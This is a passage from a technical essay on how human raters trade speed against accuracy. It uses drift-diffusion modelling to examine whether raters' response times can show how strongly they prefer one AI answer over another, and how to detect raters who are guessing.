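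Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall (2014), in *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs*, apply this argument to the extreme case where two options have exactly the same value. There is then no accuracy to gain, so the best policy is to choose either as quickly as possible. A drift-diffusion chooser with a fixed threshold would wait until noise pushed the evidence to the threshold. They argue that most choices outside the laboratory reward people according to the value of what they choose, and that the usual experiments, which reward only correct answers, are unrepresentative.

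A quick choice between equally good answers also does little harm to a reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer in such a pair a 50% chance of being chosen, and random choices produce an even split.

But the argument fails when two answers only look equal. Two replies to a question about a child's medicine may be similar in tone, length and organisation, while one gives ten times the correct dose in its last paragraph. Until the rater notices the dose, the evidence stays balanced, and a rater who follows the unknown-gap rule concludes that the choice hardly matters. The model's normal distributions make such a pair very unlikely. They describe differences that show up gradually throughout the text, so in the model a long balance is good evidence that the difference is small.

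Even if most pairs that look equal really are close in quality, rare faults can matter more than ordinary differences. Suppose that in one such pair in twenty, one answer has a hidden fault that matters 40 times as much as a typical difference in quality. A rater who picks at random chooses the faulty answer in half of those pairs, so the average loss across all pairs that look equal is $0.05 \times 0.5 \times 40 = 1$ typical difference. A check that reliably found the fault would therefore be worth, on average, as much per pair as avoiding one ordinary wrong choice.

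Pirrone and colleagues make an exception for life-or-death decisions, such as whether to flee from a possible predator. An animal facing such a decision does need to trade speed against accuracy and weigh how bad each kind of mistake is. A rater may do better to stop comparing style once the answers seem equal, and spend the remaining time checking the claims that could do harm.

### Do people lower their thresholds?

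Slow choices are often less accurate than quick ones, but this alone doesn't show that the threshold falls. The table gives the accuracy of choices made at three different times. The fixed threshold is 1, and the falling threshold is $2/(1+t)$. Items either all have a drift rate of 1 or have drift rates that vary as in the confidence formula above (calculated from the drift-diffusion model):

| Threshold | Drift rates | Choice at time 1 | Choice at time 3 | Choice at time 7 |
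|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | All equal | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Fixed | Varied | 76% | 69% | 64% |
| Falling | All equal | 88% | 73% | 62% |
| Falling | Varied | 76% | 60% | 54% |

When items vary in difficulty, slower choices are less accurate under both fixed and falling thresholds, because the quick choices are mostly about easy items. Researchers can tell the two kinds of threshold apart more clearly by looking at items of equal difficulty.

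Drugowitsch and colleagues studied two monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots. Among displays with the same strength of motion, accuracy rose briefly and then fell as response times increased. They also fitted their model to six people who made about 560 judgments each. A changing threshold fitted better than a fixed one for all six people and both monkeys. But they compared their model with the simplest fixed-threshold model, which had only three parameters, while theirs had 11 more for the people and 12 more for the monkeys. Fixed-threshold models in which the drift rate varies even between similar displays can also produce slow errors.

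They then worked backwards from people's behaviour to the cost of time that would make it optimal. The estimated cost rose during each decision, starting by about 150 milliseconds for the people and after roughly 400 and 650 milliseconds for the monkeys. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that some pattern of costs can make almost any threshold optimal, so this is more an interpretation of the behaviour than a test of whether it was optimal. Recordings from the monkeys' brains give more independent support. Activity associated with both choices rose together over time, equally for easy and hard displays, as the theory predicts for a person or animal that doesn't know the difficulty in advance.

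In an experiment on preferences, 39 hungry people rated 70 foods and then made 100 choices between pairs of them. When Fudenberg and colleagues reanalysed the data, a falling threshold fitted significantly better than a constant one for 36 of the 39. Only 12 people showed a significant difference in speed between correct choices, where they chose the food they had rated higher, and incorrect ones, perhaps because each person made few errors. All 12 were faster when correct. The analysis treats the ratings as exact measures of value. Bhui avoided this problem in 2018 by having people judge moving dots for a payoff that depended on how many more dots moved one way than the other. Quicker decisions were again more accurate, and a falling threshold again fitted better than a constant one.

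Paul Cisek and colleagues proposed the urgency-gating model in 2009, after an experiment in which the evidence changed during each decision. People watched tokens jump one at a time from a central circle into one of two others, and predicted which would end up with more. They accepted weaker evidence as time passed, and an early lead that later tokens had cancelled out had little effect on when they decided. However, the tokens stayed on the screen, so people could see the current score without remembering earlier ones. *The computations that support simple decision-making* (Evans, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) compared urgency gating directly with the drift-diffusion model and found that people did accumulate evidence, with little sign that earlier evidence faded. This counts against urgency gating but does not rule out falling thresholds, since people could accumulate evidence and lower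 their thresholds at the same time.

The broadest comparison favours fixed thresholds. *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues, 2015) analysed nine data sets from humans and monkeys. A fixed threshold fit better for most of the humans, while the support for falling thresholds came mainly from monkeys. The researchers suggest that the amount of practice may matter, and monkeys in such studies are usually highly practised. They also warn that it is hard to distinguish the two kinds of model using choices and response times.

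Later studies have found falling thresholds in people under particular conditions. Palestro, Weichart and colleagues (2018), in *Some task demands induce collapsing bounds*, found them when people sometimes chose when to answer and sometimes had to answer at a signal. Kelly, Corbett and O'Connell (2020), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prior-informed perceptual decision-making in humans*, combined brain recordings with modeling and found strong urgency in every condition they tested. In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* (2025), the experimenters made slow answers riskier by cancelling a small share of trials when the person hadn't answered soon enough. Thresholds fell during decisions even before this change, and more steeply after it.

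People can therefore lower their thresholds during a decision, but they don't do so in every task. Raters work under several of the conditions that seem to encourage it. They judge hundreds of items of mixed difficulty, and those paid per label lose money by spending longer on each item. We don't know whether raters do lower their thresholds, because all these experiments used decisions that took a few seconds at most.

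### Late choices in long ratings

If raters' thresholds do fall, a choice after fifteen minutes rests on less net evidence than a choice after five, and is less likely to be right. This is compatible with the speed–accuracy trade-off because it concerns raters who choose when to stop. Fudenberg and colleagues identify three effects. People who take longer gather more information, which makes late choices more accurate. But people also stop early when the evidence happens to be clear, and they get clear evidence more often on easy items, both of which make late choices less accurate by comparison. In the unknown-gap version, these last two effects together at least cancel the benefit of extra information when the chooser starts with accurate beliefs about how much options differ.

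Forcing raters to finish within five minutes would therefore not improve their late choices, because they would have even less information about the same difficult pairs.

*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) analysed moves in real chess games and found that players took longer over difficult positions and that faster moves tended to be better. This fits models in which people are unsure how good each option is. However, a chess player can see the whole board from the start, while a rater may take several minutes to reach the paragraph that decides the rating.

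Raters also tend to read one answer at a time, whereas Fudenberg and colleagues assume equal attention to both options. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) relaxes this assumption. In its model, a chooser who is more uncertain about one option should start by studying only that one, and earlier choices are still at least as accurate as later ones. But this chooser can switch or stop at any moment, while a rater can't compare two answers before opening both.

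The prediction applies best to one rater working on one kind of task. A patient rater may be slower and more accurate than a hurried colleague, and the same rater may sensibly spend longer on medical answers than on jokes because they can differ more in value. The prediction also depends on incentives. In *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), an earlier version of their paper, Fudenberg and colleagues note that when experimenters reward people for speed, slower choices become the more accurate ones. A company that discarded its slowest labels without allowing for differences in raters, tasks and incentives could lose the work of its most careful raters.

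## Fast errors, slow errors and confidence

In laboratory tasks, errors are sometimes faster than correct answers and sometimes slower. The simplest drift-diffusion model can't explain either pattern, because it predicts the same average time for errors and correct answers. A company worried about careless work might discard its fastest labels, which would help if mistakes were usually quick, but they may not be.

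*Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions* (Ratcliff and Rouder, 1998) reports fast and slow errors in the same person. Three students each judged about 8,000 times whether a square of pixels was bright or dark. When the instructions emphasised accuracy, one student's correct answers on the clearest squares took about 450 milliseconds, and the rare errors took 350 to 400. On harder squares, correct answers took 750 to 850 milliseconds and errors took 900 to 1,000. Ratcliff and Rouder explained both patterns by letting the starting point of the evidence and the drift rate vary from one item to the next.

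### Early leanings and hard items

A rater may lean towards one answer before weighing either, perhaps because it looks more polished. In the model, the evidence then starts closer to that answer's threshold. Suppose that A is always the better answer, the drift rate is 1, and the thresholds are +1 for A and −1 for the other answer. The evidence starts at +0.5 on half the items and at −0.5 on the other half. From −0.5, it is half a unit from the wrong threshold and one and a half units from the right one. The items that start there produce 92% of the errors, and most of those errors happen quickly because the distance is short. Errors take 0.46 units of time on average and correct answers take 0.65 (calculated from the drift-diffusion model).

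Differences in difficulty have the opposite effect. Suppose that the evidence always starts at zero and the threshold is 1, but half the items are easy, with a drift rate of 2, and half are hard, with a drift rate of 0.25. The rater gets 1.8% of the easy items wrong and takes 0.48 units of time on each. On the hard items, the figures are 37.8% and 0.98. Errors on each kind of item take as long as correct answers, but 95% of all errors come from hard items, while 61% of correct answers come from easy ones. The average time for an error is therefore

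$$\frac{0.018\times0.48+0.378\times0.98}{0.018+0.378}\approx0.96$$

The same calculation for correct answers gives 0.68.

When both quantities vary, errors can be fast on the clearest items and slow on the harder ones, as they were for Ratcliff and Rouder's student. On a very clear item, the evidence rarely reaches the wrong threshold unless it starts near that threshold. *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat* simulated one decision-maker that behaved like a rat and another that behaved like a human. Errors and correct answers differed in speed until the researchers removed both kinds of variation.

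Slow errors can have other causes too. A falling threshold produces them. Ratcliff and Rouder also suggest that decisions lasting much longer than a second probably involve several attempts, perhaps using different information or thresholds. A rater who reads both answers without deciding and starts again may be doing something similar.

### Guessing and lowering the threshold

In the fast-guess model, which Ollman proposed in 1966, quick errors are guesses. Guesses and controlled judgments each take a fixed average time, so when people hurry by guessing more often, accuracy falls in a straight line as average time falls.

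The table shows four ways for a rater to be right about 80% of the time. It assumes that a guess takes 0.05 units of time and is right half the time (all calculated from the drift-diffusion model):

| Rater's behaviour | Correct | Mean time for errors | Mean time for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a threshold of 0.7 on every item ($v=1$) | 80% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Starts with a lean towards one answer ($v=1$, $b=1$) | 81% | 0.46 | 0.65 |
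| Judges a mixture of easy and hard items ($v=2$ or 0.25, $b=1$) | 80% | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Guesses on one item in five ($v=1$, $b=1$) | 80% | 0.40 | 0.67 |

A rater who lowers the threshold uses less evidence for every label, while a rater who guesses on one item in five weighs the evidence fully on the other four. Very easy pairs can reveal the difference. With a drift rate of 3, the rater with the lower threshold is wrong 1.5% of the time and the guesser 10%, because half of the guesses are wrong however obvious the answer is.

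In 1971 Yellott devised a test that uses response times. Vandierendonck gives his formula for the average time of a controlled judgment:

$$\text{time of controlled judgments}=\frac{P_cM_c-P_eM_e}{P_c-P_e}$$

$P_c$ and $P_e$ are the proportions of correct answers and errors, and $M_c$ and $M_e$ are their mean times. Guesses are right and wrong equally often, so subtracting cancels them out. For the guesser in the table, the formula gives (0.80 × 0.67 − 0.20 × 0.40) / 0.60, or 0.76, which is the time the rater takes when not guessing. For the rater with the lower threshold, it gives 0.42. If a company told its raters to hurry and this estimate stayed the same, the raters would probably be guessing more often. If it fell, they would probably have lowered their thresholds.

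Yellott found that the estimate barely changed between deadlines or between people, as the fast-guess model predicts. But Heitz points out that Yellott's task, telling colours apart, may have been so easy that people had to guess to meet the deadlines.

Guessing is an inefficient way to hurry if it saves only decision time. The rater in the table would have to guess on nearly half the items to reach the average time of 0.42, and would be right only 70% of the time. Guessing is more tempting when it also saves reading time, as in the pay calculations above.

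Extreme time pressure can also make people guess. Rafiei and Rahnev had 20 people judge the tilt of a striped patch under five levels of time pressure, and concluded that the drift-diffusion model could not explain the results. Ratcliff and Kang (2021) reanalysed the data in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects*. Under the greatest pressure, answers given within 300 milliseconds were right about 52% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. Some came after only 31 milliseconds, too soon to be a reaction to the patch. Some people's response times had two separate peaks, one for guesses and one for judgments.

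Ratcliff and Kang combined guesses with ordinary drift-diffusion decisions in one model, which fitted the data well. They estimated that people guessed on about 74% of trials at the highest level of pressure, 20% at the next level and none at the other three. But they set any estimate below 10% to zero, so people may have guessed occasionally at the lower levels too. They warn that fast guesses are a particular risk in online tasks and wherever nobody supervises people closely.

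The second and fourth rows of the table have almost the same average times, but the very fastest answers distinguish an early lean from guessing. In these examples, the leaning rater's fastest answers are right 73% of the time and the guesser's 50%. The difference would shrink if the leaning rater started closer to the thresholds.

### Why quick answers feel more certain

People are usually more confident in answers they reach quickly, but the correlation can be weak. In *The relationship between confidence and gaze-at-nothing oculomotor dynamics during decision-making*, people chose between images and reported their confidence. The average correlation between confidence and decision time ranged from −0.10 to −0.32 across four experiments. Even at −0.32, decision time accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in confidence.

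Quick answers usually go with high confidence when the instructions stay the same, but telling people to hurry can lower their confidence. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts (2022) had 32 people judge the direction of moving dots and then rate their confidence from 1 to 6. When the instructions emphasised speed, average response time fell from 832 to 650 milliseconds, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 76.2%, and average confidence fell slightly, from 4.65 to 4.55. *Evidence or Confidence* describes a similar pattern for accuracy. People are more accurate when they set a higher threshold, which slows them down, but under any one set of conditions their slower answers are less accurate.

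A time limit can also make people less confident on tasks that take minutes. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, people solving visual puzzles were less accurate and less confident with a 20-minute limit than with no limit, although 20 minutes was enough for most of them to finish comfortably.

Time pressure doesn't always reduce confidence. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* tested nurses and nursing students on simulated patients. Time pressure made them more confident about easy cases and less confident about difficult ones. Experienced nurses had an average confidence of 80%, against 73% for students, but both groups were right about 74% of the time, as calculated from the study's average confidence and overconfidence scores. A company that gave more weight to confident labels would have favoured the experienced nurses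 without gaining accuracy.

### Evidence after the choice

The basic drift-diffusion model can't explain why people feel surer of some choices than others, because in it the net evidence always equals the threshold at the moment of choice. In 2010 Pleskac and Busemeyer proposed that evidence keeps arriving after the choice, and that confidence depends on where the evidence stands when the person reports it. They tested this by asking people which of two lines was longer and which of two cities had more inhabitants. In their model, people tend to be confident in quick answers because these are mostly about easy items, which keep supplying strong evidence after the choice.

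The model also explains how people notice their own mistakes. Suppose a person with a drift rate of 1 and a threshold of 1 chooses the wrong answer and keeps weighing the evidence for another half unit of time. By then, the evidence favours the correct answer in 24% of cases. If the threshold is 0.7, this rises to 39%, because the person made the mistake on weaker evidence (both figures calculated from the model).

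Desender and colleagues found this effect when they measured how well people's confidence separated correct answers from errors, relative to how well they could tell the directions apart. On this measure, a score of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the choice. The average score was 0.51 when the instructions emphasised accuracy and 0.74 when they emphasised speed. The score was higher under speed instructions because people made more premature errors, which are easier to notice, not because they had become better at judging themselves. When the researchers instead measured the strength of the evidence after the choice, the instructions made no difference.

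Lower thresholds were also associated with higher scores in four other data sets, totalling 430 people, where the instructions did not mention speed. If this holds for raters, a company that selects people whose confidence matches their accuracy might end up choosing those who rush.

In *Post choice information integration* (2015), researchers changed what people could still see after making a choice. This changed how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, which is direct evidence that people use information that arrives after they choose when judging their confidence.

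### Time as evidence of difficulty

Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, tested whether elapsed time itself lowers confidence. Six people judged whether dots were moving up or down. They chose a direction by looking at one of two bars, and reported how sure they were by where along the bar they looked. They did both in a single eye movement, so they had no time to revise their confidence after choosing.

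In this task, people were less confident in their slower answers when the motion was equally strong, even if the researchers showed exactly the same sequence of dots again. People were also more confident in their quick errors than in their slow ones.

The researchers then lengthened some decisions without adding useful evidence. In some of the displays with the weakest motion, they played the preceding frames backwards for 160 milliseconds to cancel the evidence those frames had provided. The five people in this experiment took an average of 223 milliseconds longer. Their accuracy did not change detectably, but their confidence fell by about as much as the delay predicted. The reversal could not cancel random activity in the brain, so it may also have made the evidence noisier. But for four of the five people, confidence fell more than the small changes in accuracy could explain.

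Kiani and colleagues suggest that people learn to treat a long decision as a sign of a difficult one. *The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026) describes a model that produces a similar effect without tracking time. In the model, a person collects separate pieces of evidence until one answer is far enough ahead, and confidence is the share of those pieces that support the choice. If the person stops at a lead of three, a quick choice might rest on three pieces to none, which gives 100% confidence, while a slow choice might rest on eleven to eight, which gives 58%.

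The two accounts are compatible, and both are needed because elapsed time alone can't explain why confidence changes with what people see after they choose, while this later evidence can't explain the results from the single eye movement. *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* found that people revise their confidence as more evidence arrives, just as they revise their choices. Modeling in *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models* (Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch, 2024) also supports a role for time. But Kiani and colleagues say it is unclear whether their finding extends to longer and more complex decisions, and a rater may take longer simply because the answers are long.

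### What a quick label can mean

A quick label may come from an easy pair, an early lean toward one answer or a guess, so a single time limit can't separate good labels from bad ones. In the mixture of easy and hard items described above, answers given after 0.25 units of time are right 87% of the time, and those given after two units are right 65% of the time. Discarding the quickest labels would remove some of this rater's best ones but the guesser's worst. Methods that treat a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference have the same problem.

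A company could add some very easy pairs where the better answer is known, since frequent errors on these suggest guessing. It could also repeat some pairs with the two answers in the opposite order. A rater who quickly chooses whichever answer comes first probably has an early lean towards that position, or isn't reading at all. Records of which parts of the text appeared on the rater's screen would help separate these explanations.

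The company should also compare accuracy at different speeds among pairs of similar length and difficulty. *Fast and slow errors* uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate how accuracy changes with response time. If a rater's fastest answers are no better than chance even on easy pairs, the company has a good case for discarding them. The cut-off time would have to be longer for longer texts, and it would still miss raters who guess but wait before clicking.

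Asking raters how confident they are could help too, but the timing matters. A rater who clicks "A much better" gives a choice and its strength together, much as Kiani's participants did, and may express the strongest preference when making a quick mistake. If the platform waited a few seconds before asking how sure the rater was, with both answers still on the screen, the rater could notice the mistake and change the label.

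## Response time as a measure of how strongly a rater prefers

A preference label records which answer a rater chose, but not how much better the rater found it. Reporting that takes raters extra effort, whereas a platform can record response times without asking them to do more. If raters decide faster when one answer is much better, a reward model could learn from those times how much better one answer is than the other.

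In a 2010 food-choice experiment, which Fudenberg and colleagues later reanalysed, Krajbich and colleagues found that people chose faster when they had rated one food much higher than the other. The drift-diffusion model predicts this pattern because a stronger preference raises the drift rate, which shortens decisions. In 2019 Konovalov and Krajbich used response times to infer how strong people's preferences were.

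### Dividing choices by time

Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The average of these numbers over many repetitions is the expected choice. A rater who chooses A 88.1% of the time has an expected choice of 0.881 − 0.119, or 0.76. In the drift-diffusion model, dividing the expected choice by the mean decision time gives the drift rate divided by the threshold:

$$\frac{\text{expected choice}}{\text{mean decision time}}=\frac{v}{b}$$

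The average finishing point of the evidence, used earlier to check the mean decision time by hand, equals both $v$ times the mean decision time and $b$ times the expected choice. Setting these two expressions equal gives the formula.

With a drift rate and threshold of 1, the ratio is 0.76 / 0.76, or 1. Halving the drift rate halves the ratio, but so does doubling the threshold, so a low ratio can mean either a weak preference or a cautious rater. The choices help to separate the two. The logarithm of the odds of choosing A, which we can call $L$, equals $2vb$. If $R$ is the ratio, then

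$$v=\sqrt{\frac{LR}{2}}\qquad\qquad b=\sqrt{\frac{L}{2R}}$$

A rater with $L=2$ and $R=0.25$ therefore has a drift rate of 0.5 and a threshold of 2.

The formula assumes that the rater starts with no lean towards either answer. Suppose a rater has no preference, but the evidence starts halfway to A's threshold. The rater chooses A 75% of the time and takes 0.75 units on average, so the ratio is 0.67, which would look like a fairly clear preference for A (calculated from the model).

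### Learning more from easy comparisons

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio in a bandit, a program that learns by repeatedly choosing what to try or ask next. The program shows a person pairs of options to compare and has to find the person's favourite within a fixed total time. It describes each option by a list of features and models its value as a weighted sum of them. After showing the same pair several times, it divides the sum of the choices by the sum of the decision times, then estimates the feature weights by linear regression on these ratios.

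The researchers give the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product. Customers make the same choice whether they dislike a product mildly or strongly, but they skip it faster when the dislike is strong.

Response times can distinguish stronger preferences from weaker ones much better than choices alone. With a threshold of 1, a person with a drift rate of 2 chooses the less preferred option about 1.8 times in 100, and a person with a drift rate of 3 does so about 0.2 times in 100, so a hundred choices from each will often fail to distinguish them. Their mean decision times are 0.48 and 0.33, and after 100 choices each, this difference is about four times its standard error (calculated from the model).

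In simulations based on three sets of human choices and response times, the program learned faster when it used the response times. But the analysis by Li and colleagues suggests that response times may not help when people set low thresholds, so they might add least for raters who hurry through a queue.

### When each pair has only one label

Companies usually collect one label, or a few, for each pair of answers, so they can't calculate an average time for each pair. Dividing each choice by its own response time and averaging the results overestimates the drift rate, because very quick choices produce very large ratios. When the true drift rate and the threshold are both 1, this method gives 1.68 (calculated from the model).

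Sawarni and colleagues get around this by predicting the average time for a pair from the times recorded for other pairs. Their method first trains a rough reward model on the choices alone and a second model that predicts decision times. It then trains the final reward model to minimise the average of

$$\left(y-(T-\hat t\,)\,\tilde r-r\,\hat t\,\right)^2$$

Here $y$ is the choice (+1 or −1), $T$ is the recorded decision time and $\hat t$ is the predicted time. The rough and final estimates of the score difference between the two answers are $\tilde r$ and $r$. The threshold is 1, so the true difference equals the drift rate.

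The middle term corrects for errors in the predicted time. Without it, a predicted time that is 20% too short makes the estimated difference 25% too large. With it, the remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the predicted time and the rough estimate. If both are 20% too low, the formula gives a final estimate that is only 5% too high. The final model can therefore be accurate even if both of the models it relies on are mediocre.

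For reward models that are weighted sums of features, the researchers proved that response times help most when the differences in score are large. As these differences grow, the error from using choices alone increases exponentially, while the error from their method increases much more slowly. Li and colleagues found the same advantage on easy pairs.

Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images that AI models made from written prompts. They rated the quality of each image with an existing scoring model, and simulated raters' choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model. Their method estimated the scores more accurately than training on choices alone. However, real raters may not follow the drift-diffusion model exactly, as the simulated raters did.

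### Averaging raters who disagree

The methods above either assume that everyone shares the same preferences or learn one person's preferences at a time. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* tries to estimate the average preference of people who disagree, even if each person gives only one anonymous label.

Suppose one rater strongly prefers A, with a drift rate of 2, and three mildly prefer B, each with a drift rate of −0.5. All have a threshold of 1. The average drift rate is 0.125, which slightly favours A, but the model implies that the four raters choose A only 45% of the time. It also implies that the rater who prefers A takes 0.48 units of time on average, against 0.92 for each of the others, so response times show a difference in strength that is lost when choices are only counted.

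The method first estimates the shared threshold from the fastest responses. It then turns each label into an estimate of the drift rate, positive for A and negative for B, with a size that depends on the response time. Any one estimate may be far off, but the researchers proved that the average is correct if the model holds and the threshold is known. They also proved that when the method estimates the threshold, the average approaches the correct value as the amount of data grows.

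The table shows how much a choice of A counts when the threshold is 1 (calculated from the researchers' formula):

| Decision time | Estimated drift rate |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | +19 |
| 0.25 | +3.0 |
| 0.5 | +1.0 |
| 1 | +0.16 |
| 2 | less than +0.01 |

The estimate depends almost entirely on quick choices. Under the model, a choice after 0.05 units is nearly impossible, but a rater who guesses might answer that quickly, and one such guess would count as much as 19 choices made after half a unit. Guesses split evenly between the two answers would cancel out on average but make the estimate much less precise, while guesses that favour the longer answer would bias it towards long answers.

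Averaging also requires a judgment about whose preferences should count for more. In this method, a strong preference can outweigh several weak ones, so strengths must be comparable between people. The researchers connect this to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting procedure based only on people's rankings can satisfy a few basic conditions of fairness and efficiency. Measuring how strongly people prefer one option to another can avoid this problem. But a drift rate also reflects how quickly someone understands the text. An expert who sees at once that answer A has the better proof would count for more than a novice who cares just as much about correctness. That may be desirable when people rate mathematics, but it is harder to justify for jokes.

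### A test on choices about money

The researchers tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people. Each choice was between a sum from $0.50 to $9.50 today and $10 after a delay of between one day and a year. They wanted to estimate the average weight people gave to the amount of money and the delay. Because the overall scale of these weights can't be determined from choices alone, they compared only the weights' proportions, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are exactly the same.

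The researchers drew random samples of up to 5,000 choices, ignoring who had made each one. At the largest sample size, the weights estimated using response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average weights they were trying to recover. The standard Bradley–Terry model levelled off between 0.993 and 0.994. These similarities correspond to angular errors of just under 4 degrees with response times and between 6 and 7 degrees with Bradley–Terry.

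The improvement is real but small. The researchers obtained the target by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and averaging the results, so it wasn't an independent measure of preference. Because each person's fitted weights depend on their threshold as well as their preferences, cautious people may have counted for more in the target. The test shows that response times help to recover this average from anonymous data, but not whether they measure strength of preference correctly.

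### Using only the order of the times

*ResponseRank* makes the weaker assumption that, within a group of similar labels, faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. It doesn't convert times into drift rates. A group might contain one rater's labels on pairs of similar length. The method then compares each rater's times only with that rater's other times, so raters don't need to share a threshold.

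Within each group, the method ranks the labels from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. Suppose a group has two labels, and the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one by $s_1$ for the faster label and $s_2$ for the slower one. The probability it gives to the observed ranking is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

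The 1 in each denominator represents a dummy comparison with a difference of zero. This comparison always comes last, so the reward model learns to score chosen answers above rejected ones. If the faster label has a difference of 2 and the slower one a difference of 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.49. Swapping the differences lowers this to 0.22, so training pushes the model towards a larger difference for the faster label. With only one label in the group, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

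In simulations, the method needed only 61 to 83% of the data to match Bradley–Terry. Of the three ways of simulating people, the drift-diffusion model produced the smallest improvement in accuracy. With all the data, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.7% with that model, and from 77.7% to 82.1% when the simulation had no noise.

In the drift-diffusion model, a single response time is weak evidence of how strongly a rater prefers one output. With a threshold of 1, a rater chooses faster on a pair with a drift rate of 1 than on a pair with a drift rate of 0.25 only 58% of the time. Raising the stronger preference's drift rate to 2 increases this to only 73% (both figures are calculated from the model).

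### Real labels on AI answers

The researchers then used MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between AI answers. It has 10,461 pairs, each with labels from four people, and 227 people took part. The researchers trained reward models on one randomly chosen label per pair, and tested several ways of estimating how strong each preference was. They scored the results on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models that uses different prompts and answers. The table gives averages over 30 training runs from *ResponseRank*:

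| Measure of preference strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Strength stated by the rater (slight or clear) | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6% |

Response times did no better than random numbers, and using either was worse than ignoring preference strength. On held-out pairs from MultiPref itself, however, both did slightly better than Bradley–Terry (72.4% for response times and 72.2% for random numbers, against 70.9%). The ranking method therefore seems to help somewhat even when the times are uninformative.

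The method worked when it had a better measure of preference strength than response time. When it used agreement, it matched the final Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes several labels per pair, so needing fewer pairs doesn't reduce raters' work. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear takes only a click and worked much better than timing them, though the small improvement over Bradley–Terry could be due to chance.

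Without grouping, response times did worse than random numbers on the held-out MultiPref pairs. The researchers suggest that some people who were always fast may have given poor labels, which the method treated as strong preferences.

### Extra questions or reading time

The timer in MultiPref covered everything a person did on a pair of answers. Besides choosing one, people rated how strong their preference was, compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave reasons. The researchers suggest that this extra work hid the relationship between time and strength of preference. Someone with a clear preference might choose quickly and then spend longer explaining why.

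Reading time could also hide how strongly a rater prefers one answer. Suppose two pairs of answers both have a drift rate and threshold of 1, with time in units of five minutes, but one pair takes two minutes to read and the other takes eight. If the company includes reading time in the response time, the model gives a ratio of expected choice to mean time of 0.66 for the short pair and 0.32 for the long one, so the same preference looks about half as strong when the answers are long.

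*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows how to estimate and remove a non-decision time that is the same for every pair. For long AI answers, it suggests adding a feature to the drift rate to represent how hard the answers are to compare. But the drift rate is a weighted sum, so an extra term pushes the evidence towards one of the answers. The term can't make predicted responses slower for every long pair without also changing which answer some raters appear to prefer.

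In MultiPref, the typical rater's response time correlated with text length at +0.47. Response time's correlation with agreement among raters was only −0.05 overall and −0.08 within the typical rater's labels. The negative values mean that faster choices went with more agreement.

Even ideal data might not give a strong correlation. If drift rates are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every rater has a threshold of 1, the correlation between the size of the drift rate and decision time is about −0.24. Adding unrelated reading times with twice the standard deviation of the decision times weakens it to about −0.11 (both calculated from the model). Reading time alone, without any extra questions, could therefore bring the correlation close to the reported value.

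Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the correlation between time and agreement from −0.08 to −0.05, which suggests that differences in length were not the main problem. Longer texts took more time and tended to have slightly less agreement, so length itself produced part of the original correlation. Length had a correlation of 0.47 with time, so it accounts for only about 22% of the variation in time. People also skim, reread and look things up, and grouping texts by length doesn't remove those differences.

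In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, marking passages added less than a tenth to the time raters spent reading and choosing, which suggests that reading may matter more than extra questions. MultiPref's raters answered different questions about different texts, so the proportions may not carry over. But if they are similar, stopping the timer when the rater chooses would remove only a small part of the problem.

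Agreement between raters is also an imperfect measure of how strongly one person prefers an answer, because two people can feel strongly and disagree, for instance about whether a joke is offensive. Such disagreements would weaken the correlation between response time and agreement even if the recorded time included only the decision.

### Data that would decide between the explanations

A platform could ask for the choice first, record how long the rater takes to make it, and then show the other questions. If the extra questions were hiding the relationship between response time and preference strength, the time to choose should predict preference strength much better than the total time does, even for long answers.

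If reading is the problem, the time to the first click would still be a poor guide to preference strength for long answers, but a better one for answers of a sentence or two. The platform could also measure the time between the end of the first reading and the choice, perhaps by having raters uncover the text with the mouse. This measure would be approximate, because raters may start to form a preference before they finish reading.

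The experiment also needs a measure of preference strength that doesn't depend on time. Raters could judge the same pairs again at well-spaced intervals, to show how consistently they choose, and could state the strength of each preference after choosing. If response time predicted neither measure, even for short answers and with the timer stopped at the choice, that would cast doubt on the assumption that strong preferences produce fast choices when raters compare AI text.

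Detecting a correlation of 0.1 with 80% probability takes about 780 labels, by the usual formula for independent observations. At seven minutes per label, rating would take about 91 hours, which is affordable for a company that already pays for thousands of labels. A larger study could train one reward model with the recorded times and another with the same times shuffled among each rater's labels. If both models did equally well on new pairs, recording response times to measure preference strength would not be worth the trouble, though the times could still help identify raters who guess.

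## Time pressure and the switch to simpler ways of judging

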